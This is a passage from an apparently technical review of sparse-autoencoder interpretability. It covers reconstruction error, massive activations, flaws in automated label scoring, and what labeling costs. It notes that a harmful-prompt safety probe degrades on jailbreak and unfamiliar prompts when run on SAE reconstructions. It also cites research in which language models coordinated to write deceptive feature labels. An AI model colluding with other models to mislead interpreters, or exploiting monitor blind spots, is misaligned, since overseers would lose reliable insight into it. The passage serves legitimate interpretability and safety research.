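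Real activations can be almost as lopsided. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten language models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. The cause is a few extremely large values, known as massive activations, which often occur at particular positions in the text. If this direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained share $U$ is

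$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. When $w$ is near 1, the second term is also small, even if the SAE reconstructs the rest badly. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

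The problem is milder in Gemma Scope 2, but still large enough to matter. The share of activity left unexplained is about 2.1 times as large outside the dominant direction as it is overall, so a Gemma dictionary that leaves 15% unexplained overall would leave about 32% unexplained outside that direction. In some other public dictionaries, rescaling the activations makes the difference much smaller.

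Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. For Qwen, this reduced the error in the rest of the activation by about a third, which would still leave about 22% unexplained. For the other models they tested, the reduction was 1% to 5%. The method also reduced the damage from substitution by up to 44%.

The correction also affects which features to label first. Researchers often rank features by how much worse the model's predictions get when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another training run, because each run had built the dominant direction from a different set of features. With the correction, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 had a match, depending on the model. Without it, someone who starts with the highest-ranked features may label ones that appear in only one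 training run.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

Substitution loss measures what the missing information costs the model. Researchers often report it as a percentage of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing the activation raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction can get a high score. For example, losses of 2.0, 2.18 and 12.0 would give a score of 98.2%.

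In 2024, Gao and colleagues substituted their 16-million-feature reconstruction into GPT-4. They considered the resulting score misleading, so they compared GPT-4's loss with that of models trained with less computing power. With the reconstruction, the loss was about what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The features therefore lost an improvement in prediction that takes ten times as much computing power to achieve. The loss is an average over all text, so it doesn't identify which abilities suffered.

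*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also reports high loss recovery, averaging 98.3% across layers for Llama 3.1 8B and 99.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The same SAEs explained 77.6% and 86.8% of the variance, compared with at least 65% for the 2024 Claude dictionaries. Explained variance has probably improved, but the models and measurements differ. The paper treats the recovery scores as confirmation that the reconstructions preserve the models' predictions, but that conclusion may be too generous given GPT-4's nearly identical score.

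For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues measured the increase in loss directly. It was consistently higher when they replaced a layer's full output with the SAE's reconstruction than when they replaced only the output of its attention or feedforward component, although the SAEs left roughly the same share of variance unexplained in all three places. A likely reason is that the full output also includes what all the earlier layers added, so an error there affects more of the information the model has computed.

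The two measures can rank dictionaries differently. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs trained after removing a part of the activation that a linear formula can easily predict. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones, but the language model made better predictions when the researchers substituted them at several layers at once.

McDougall and colleagues finetuned a few of their SAEs to reduce both the reconstruction error and the change it causes in the model's predictions. This encourages an SAE to keep information that affects predictions on typical text, but gives much less weight to concepts that matter only in rare situations.

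### The "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders

A larger dictionary usually reduces the reconstruction error but may be unable to eliminate it. Gao and colleagues found that their results for GPT-4 fit a curve that levels off above zero. With $k$ active features per token, the unexplained share approaches about $0.27\,k^{-0.085}$ as the dictionary grows, which is 20% for $k = 32$ and 18% for $k = 128$. The curve can't hold at every size, since an infinitely wide dictionary could give each activation its own direction. But for realistic sizes, it suggests that activations contain something other than sparse features, perhaps including noise.

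Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They split it into two parts:

$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = B\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

The matrix $B$ is fitted to predict the error from the original activation, $\mathbf{x}$, as well as a linear map can. The predictable part, $B\mathbf{x}$, is the linear error, and the remainder, $\mathbf{r}$, is the nonlinear error. The researchers fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

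A missing feature can produce error that is a linear function of the activation. If three concepts lie along three axes and the dictionary has no feature for the third, the error on $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ is always $(0, 0, x_3)$. A matrix that keeps only the third coordinate predicts this error perfectly. If the dictionary instead has the third feature, with a JumpReLU threshold of 1, the error is 0.9 when $x_3$ is 0.9 and zero when $x_3$ is 1.1, and no linear function can produce that jump.

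Engels and colleagues could predict between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. They also compared Gemma Scope dictionaries of different sizes with similar numbers of active features. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell slightly. Larger dictionaries therefore seem to recover missing features but leave most of the nonlinear error.

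A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. Labels for the nonlinear-error SAE's features also scored about 5 percentage points lower. These differences are fairly small, so the nonlinear error may still contain some features worth finding.

The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A more powerful encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error. Using the SAE outputs of earlier components reduced the nonlinear error more, though these outputs could predict only 6% to 10% of the total error.

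### A probe trained on the reconstruction

The DeepMind experiment on harmful prompts included a test of whether SAEs lose information that matters for safety. Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. Both probes could use every number in the vector, so limiting a probe to a few features can't explain the difference, and neither can bad labels. These are the reductions in AUROC from using the reconstruction:

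| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the probe worked nearly as well on the reconstructions as on the original activations. On unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks, its AUROC fell from about 0.999 to 0.951 with the reconstructions, or to 0.960 with the finetuned SAE. The probe therefore ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time (4% after finetuning), up from 0.1% with the original activations.

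This is a serious loss for a safety monitor, because attackers are likely to use prompts that its developers haven't seen. It also shows that a reconstruction that works well on ordinary text may not preserve what matters in unusual cases. But the test covers only one task. Some of the loss may also have occurred because the second probe learned a different pattern during training, even if the reconstruction still contained enough information for a better probe.

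### Whether the missing part matters

The activity that features leave out is a fundamental problem for enumerative safety. If nobody finds a feature labeled "sabotage", the model may have no such concept, or the concept may be too rare to have its own feature, spread over several features, or lost in the reconstruction error. Explained variance below 100% can't rule out that last possibility, because a rare concept has almost no effect on an average over many tokens.

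An investigator can partly guard against this by measuring the reconstruction error on each token, which only requires subtracting the reconstruction from the activation. Engels and colleagues found that large and small dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly, so the investigator could look more closely at those tokens. However, a large error doesn't show what is missing, and in the yes-or-no example a very small error contained the whole answer.

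The activity that features leave out matters less to someone looking for leads, because an experiment can confirm a lead no matter how much the dictionary missed. McDougall and colleagues hope Gemma Scope 2 will help solve open problems that include how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

Still, the missing features tend to be for rare concepts, and the strange behavior that people most want to investigate is often rare too. Training on more relevant text may help, but in the DeepMind test, finetuning on chats recovered only about a fifth of the loss on unfamiliar prompts. Labeling more of the existing features is unlikely to reveal a problem whose cause has no feature.

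## Are the labels accurate, and should people or models write them?

A label can become useless because its feature has no counterpart in a new dictionary, but it can also be wrong from the start. For example, the feature that separated texts about Italy from others was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Retraining the dictionary wouldn't have revealed the mistake. If the feature had reappeared, a program that copies labels between matching features would have copied the wrong label.

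A better writer, whether a person or a model, can correct a wrong label, but relabeling a feature can't make it reappear in another dictionary.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, count a feature as representing a concept if it activates reliably when the concept appears in the text and if changing the feature changes the concept's role in the model's output. They tried to repeat Anthropic's 2024 results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and could extract features and steer the model. But the steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart.

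Most label scores test only part of this standard, because detection and fuzzing don't measure the feature's effect on the output.

### Good scores on a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether label scores can tell a trained language model from one with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomized them in three ways:

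- They replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix.
- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters and leaves the model.
- They used the weights that Pythia's developers had saved before training began.

They trained TopK SAEs on the trained and random versions of each model, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels and score them by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the two versions overlapped. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

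The high scores depended on the input. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so the model couldn't recognize repeated words. Labels for that version scored close to chance.

A random network can still produce features that are easy to label because it treats each word consistently. Suppose an activation is the sum of a direction for "Tuesday" and a direction for "meeting". Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

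$$W(\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{m}) = W\mathbf{t} + W\mathbf{m},$$

which is again the sum of one direction for each word. An SAE can find the new direction for "Tuesday", and the label "the word Tuesday" will score well. The label is accurate, but it describes the text that went in and reveals nothing that the model has learned. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, along with the possibility that random networks make activations sparser than their inputs.

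The features differed in a way the scores did not reflect. In the random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

A high average score doesn't show that a set of labels explains how a model works. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. They recommend repeating the labeling on a randomized copy of the model and reporting both scores, which takes little extra work when a machine writes the labels.

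### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

A label can fit every example on a feature's dashboard even if the feature doesn't activate on many similar texts. Absorption is one cause. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens for features in general. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated the feature and asked it to write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

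The researchers left the label out of the prompt. In early trials, including a machine-written label had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general. EleutherAI had a related problem in 2024 when it asked a model to write texts that fit each of 300 labels. For a significant fraction of the labels, the texts didn't activate the feature. Either the label or the feature could have caused those failures, but a bad label can't be the cause when the model writing the texts never sees one.

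Tian, Tian and Hu examined 2,061 features from a dictionary of 1 million for Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9. But 82 of the 1,347 (6%) activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, the researchers had people compare passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, nearly as high as the 83% for passages that had activated it.

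Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with 1 million. A typical feature in the larger dictionaries missed about twice as many similar texts. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in all seven types of SAE they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, which greatly reduce absorption on first letters. Allowing more features to be active per token improved sensitivity.

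These averages exclude about half the features at the smaller dictionary size and 79% at the larger one. The researchers left out features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. The sensitivity of rare features, which may matter most for safety, is still unknown.

Rewriting a label can't raise a feature's sensitivity of 0.5, but the label could at least include the measurement, for example "harmful requests; activates on about half of similar texts".

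The scores can also be too low. Tian and colleagues looked at some features that had high sensitivity but poor label scores, and most seemed easy to interpret. They attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the automated test.

### A test that a rule can pass without the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a problem in the tests themselves. Neuronpedia stores fuzzing test results for many GPT-2 features. In a typical test, a language model judges the marked tokens in 25 short passages, 20 with the feature active and 5 with it inactive.

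Chen measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones. A scorer that always answers "yes" gets 20 of 25 passages right, an accuracy of 80%, but its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

The active passages are 17 tokens long, and Neuronpedia's software cuts them so that the feature's strongest activation falls in the middle. In 500 random features, 91.3% of the active passages had their peak on the ninth token. One can exploit this with a simple rule, answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the label or even the words of the passage.

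Another rule uses the number of marks. In active passages, the software marks only the tokens on which the feature is fairly strong. In inactive ones, it marks as many tokens as the feature activates on, even weakly, in an average active passage. Inactive passages therefore have more marks, averaging 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active ones.

| Balanced accuracy | GPT-2 (500 features) | Gemma 2 2B (12 features) |
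| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models that see the label | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| "Yes" if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.552 |
| Rule based on the number of marks | 0.969 | 0.981 |

The middle-token rule fails for Gemma because those passages are longer and the peak can be anywhere.

Neuronpedia saved the language models' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software and infer which version had produced them. If that inference is wrong and the marks in inactive passages were in random positions, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of 1,001 tests, which could easily be chance. The counting rule's score doesn't depend on where the marks were, because the rule doesn't use their positions.

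The finding also doesn't show that the language models relied on shortcuts. For each of three models, Chen found 16 passages in which the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. Each model correctly accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active passages and rejected all 5 inactive ones, so there was no sign of the models following the rule. It is unclear whether they used the number of marks. They tended to do better on features where counting marks also worked better, but a sharp pattern in a feature could make it easier for both methods.

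Chen also scored 49 features on ordinary text cut at random places, which removes the clue from the middle token. The scores were lower, but the features ranked in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73). Published rankings may therefore be roughly right even if the scores are inflated, though the test used only one scorer and could have missed modest changes in the order.

EleutherAI's current software uses the same random seed to choose the examples for writing a label and the examples for testing it, so the two sets can overlap. In Chen's test of 50 features, 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature had also been used to write its label.

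Despite these faults, the labels contain real information. On the randomly cut text, a commercial scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used the right label, and 0.013 when it used another feature's label. Such a gap is much better evidence than a single score, and researchers can measure it by rerunning the test with the labels shuffled.

### When scores are close to chance

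A bad score can be as hard to interpret as a good one. In May 2026, a researcher compared two ways of labeling 40 random features from a 262,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 3 27B. In the standard method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each label from the five passages that most activated the feature. In the other, it wrote each label from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the activations in those passages. Both kinds of label scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

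The researcher later found a flaw in the design. The labels were based on the five passages where each feature was strongest, but the tests used the sixth to the fifteenth, where the feature was weaker and often responded to something else. For example, one feature's top three passages were about selling products on the website Redbubble, but its lower-ranked passages included a note about a software fix and an article about an Indian bandit. The standard label mentioned Redbubble and the other label mentioned online shops, so neither fits the article about the bandit.

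The result is therefore weak evidence that both methods fail. Labels based on the full range of activations might have scored better. Some of these features may also have no consistent meaning, in which case no label would have scored well. A sample of 40 features with one score each is too little to distinguish these explanations.

### Weighting labels by how often people see them

An average label score usually counts every feature once. But a feature that is active on 20% of tokens appears in a researcher's results 2,000 times as often as one that is active on 0.01%. This is why the Google DeepMind team recommended also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

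$$\bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$'s label and $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which the feature is active.

Suppose a dictionary has 990 rare features, each active on 0.01% of tokens with a label score of 0.9, and 10 common features, each active on 20% of tokens with a score of 0.55. The ordinary average is 0.90. The weighted average is

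$$\frac{990 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.55}{990 \times 0.0001 + 10 \times 0.2} \approx 0.57.$$

On an average token, about 2.1 features are active, and 2 of them have labels that are barely better than chance. Someone reading the labels for a prompt would find most of them useless, even though 99% of the labels in the dictionary are good.

The weighted average has the opposite problem, because it barely changes when the labels for rare features are wrong. If all 990 of those labels were wrong, with scores of 0.5, it would fall only from 0.57 to 0.55. Someone looking for a rare danger also needs the ordinary average or, better, separate scores for common and rare features.

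### Do people write better labels?

There is little direct evidence. EleutherAI compared labels from several language models with labels that one of its researchers wrote for 35 features of GPT-2. It concluded that the models' labels were similar to the human ones, and that better models wrote better labels. But the sample was very small, and the researcher had helped to build the system. In Neuronpedia's early game, about half of the volunteers' labels scored higher than GPT-4's, though volunteers could choose which neurons to label.

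Both comparisons used automated scores to judge the labels, and EleutherAI warns that a label people find good may not score well. The scores may also be too noisy to show which of two decent labels is better. Chen scored 105 Neuronpedia labels for 49 features, using ten passages of ordinary text per feature. When Chen split the passages in half, the top-scoring label differed between the halves for 31% of the features. Reliably comparing a volunteer's label with a model's would require many more passages per feature.

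People could judge the labels instead, but they also make mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark which images matched the label of a neuron in a vision model. On images with known answers, the workers were wrong about 13% of the time.

That error rate is a big problem for rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a worker who checks all 1,000 will wrongly mark about 130 others as lizards. Taking the majority vote of three workers reduces the false alarms to about 46, still far more than the one real lizard. So even a correct label would seem almost unrelated to the neuron's activity.

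Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this problem by showing workers more of the images that were likely to matter, based on the neuron's activation and a prediction of each image's contents from an image model that takes little compute to run. They also used Bayes' rule to combine the workers' answers with that prediction, so that one surprising answer had less influence.

In the researchers' main study, the workers judged labels from five automated methods. The best method chose each label from a fixed list of concepts and fitted it to the neuron's whole range of activations. It averaged a correlation of 0.19, compared with about 0.12 for two newer methods based on language models. One of those was an agent that ran its own experiments and cost about $65 per 100 neurons for one of the two networks. The researchers think these methods did worse partly because they focused on the strongest activations.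 The neurons were in image models, and the researchers expect language models to do better with SAE features, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more expensive label is better.

### What labels cost now

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its system would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both less than a cent per feature. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

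Testing a label properly costs more than writing it. At EleutherAI's 2024 prices for GPT-4o mini, writing a million labels cost $160, and testing each on five passages cost $125. Testing each label on 70 passages would take 14 such batches and cost $1,750, about eleven times as much as writing the labels.

Labeling a feature was still cheap in 2026. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that drafts a label, writes test texts, records whether the feature activates on them, and revises the label after a language model criticizes it. It repeats this four times, using 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens. With GPT-4o mini, this costs $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as a label from a single call (about $0.00018). With the most expensive models, it costs up to about $0.125.

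Scoring can also be cheap. Chen estimated in October 2026 that a detection test with 100 passages per feature would cost $58 for 100,000 features with a specialized commercial model and about $588 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Human evaluation costs far more. Oikarinen and colleagues paid $0.06 for every 15 images, or $0.004 each. Having three workers check all 50,000 images in their test set would cost

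$$50{,}000 \times 3 \times \$0.004 = \$600$$

to evaluate one label for one neuron. They used 90 images and two workers instead, which cost $0.72, and accepted an expected error of 12% to 16% in the estimated correlation. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, in *Beyond Top Activations*, the version published at a 2026 conference, report that their methods need about 13 times fewer images and 3 times fewer ratings per image for the same accuracy, which cuts the cost about 40-fold. The earlier version had put the savings at 30 and 5 times. These savings are relative to choosing images at random, not to checking the whole test set.

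All of these amounts are for judging an existing label. Writing a new one takes more thought, and reading a text passage usually takes longer than glancing at an image.

### Labeling one dictionary twice

Suppose a group wants labels for a dictionary of 16,384 features, and the researchers who trained it later replace it with a new one of the same size. The example rests on these assumptions:

- A volunteer needs three minutes per label, and no two volunteers label the same feature.
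- Half of the features have a match in the new dictionary. Delisle and Tan found rates between 44% and 68% in the models they tested.
- Volunteers keep the labels of matched features, while a model simply labels the whole new dictionary again.
- After several retrainings, volunteers reuse labels only from the dictionary just before.
- The cost of collecting example texts is left out, since both people and models need them.

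The first labeling takes volunteers 16,384 × 3 minutes, or 819 hours. The model's costs use the 2026 prices above.

| Who writes the labels | First dictionary | One retraining | Total after five retrainings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers | 819 hours | 410 hours more | 2,867 hours |
| Model, one call per label, with a detection test | $12 | $12 more | $74 |
| Agent with a small model | $98 | $98 more | $590 |
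| Agent with an expensive model | up to $2,048 | up to $2,048 more | up to $12,288 |

Retraining makes the same fraction of labels obsolete whoever wrote them. If $N$ is the number of features, $q$ the share that survive and $c$ the cost of a label, the wasted effort is

$$N(1-q)\,c.$$

Only $c$ differs. If a volunteer's time is worth $15 an hour, a three-minute label costs $0.75, about a thousand times as much as a model's label with a detection test. One retraining then wastes about $6,100 of volunteer time, compared with about $6 of computing. The first round of volunteer labeling would cost $12,288, as much as labeling all six dictionaries with the expensive agent.

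Apart from the difference in cost, human labeling is harder to repeat. One person can rerun a labeling program overnight, but volunteers have to agree to do similar work again, knowing that their previous labels became obsolete. At three minutes per label, labeling a dictionary of 1 million features by hand would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

Volunteers would also have to check the labels they carry over, because features with matching directions can still behave differently. At 30 seconds per label, that would add 68 hours to each retraining. Volunteers could lose even more of their work if they start with the features that matter most to the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, so someone who spent two and a half hours labeling those 50 would keep three labels, or about nine minutes of work.

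The exact numbers depend on the guess of three minutes per label, but the conclusion would hold even at one minute, because the first round would still take 273 hours. The conclusion could change if nobody replaced the dictionary, since no work would be wasted. Even then, human labels would have to be much better than model labels to justify the extra time, and the evidence doesn't show that they are.

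### The work that is left for people

People can still do a lot by checking a random sample of machine-written labels. Suppose 80% of the labels in a dictionary are right. A careful check of 400 would estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} \approx 0.04$$

Checking a sample of 400 labels at three minutes each takes 20 hours, whether the dictionary has 16,000 features or 16 million. After the dictionary is retrained, people can check a new sample in 20 hours instead of spending 410 hours writing replacement labels.

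The checkers need to be reliable, because with a 13% error rate they would report that only about 72% of the labels were right. They should also type in new texts that fit the label, since the dashboard doesn't show texts that fit but fail to activate the feature. Checking a sample can't show that every label in the dictionary is right. Even if all 400 sampled labels were right, up to about 0.7% of the others could be wrong, or 7,000 labels in a dictionary of 1 million.

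Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, try to get more from each human judgment. Their system displays labels from three language models for each of 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, with three scores per label. A person first judges 20 or 30 typical cases, then cases where a classifier is uncertain, and finally some where several classifiers disagree. The system uses these judgments to classify the remaining features.

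The categories distinguish bad features from bad labels. A feature may respond to unrelated texts, or two features may divide one concept arbitrarily. In other cases, the feature may be fine but the labels miss a spelling pattern or a shared topic. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A label that misses a spelling pattern needs a better prompt, while a feature without any pattern needs a better SAE or should go unlabeled.

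The system extends these judgments with a classifier that predicts whether a label is good using only label scores, agreement between the models and activation statistics. If the scores have faults like the ones Chen found, the classifier can spread those faults across the dictionary. Agreement between three language models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point to research in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels. A person who reads the example texts before the labels provides a more independent check.

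Experts' time is probably better spent designing tests than writing labels. Once someone has thought of a test, such as a random-weight baseline or a shuffled-label control, anyone can apply it to every future dictionary, so it stays useful after retraining. Models can do some of this work too. The agent described above already designs tests for individual labels, and AI assistants helped Chen write the experiment code and draft the proofs.

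Some features are also hard for a model to describe. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature in a small Pythia model that is active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. Llama 3 couldn't explain the feature from those examples. The feature promotes tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself", and when Llama was given a list of these tokens, it corrected its label without human help.

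This suggests trying automated methods before asking a person. A program can recognize features that respond to a single word in any context, because they stay active when the word appears among random tokens. A language model can label most of the others. If the examples aren't enough, it can try again with the tokens the feature promotes or the results of an intervention. EleutherAI found that extra information didn't significantly improve scores on average and sometimes made the labels vaguer, so it makes sense to use it only for difficult cases.

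Human curiosity could be most valuable for the remaining features, since they might represent something people have no ready word for. They might also be accidents of one training run, so before anyone spends an afternoon on one, it is worth checking whether it reappears with another seed and whether removing it changes what the model does.
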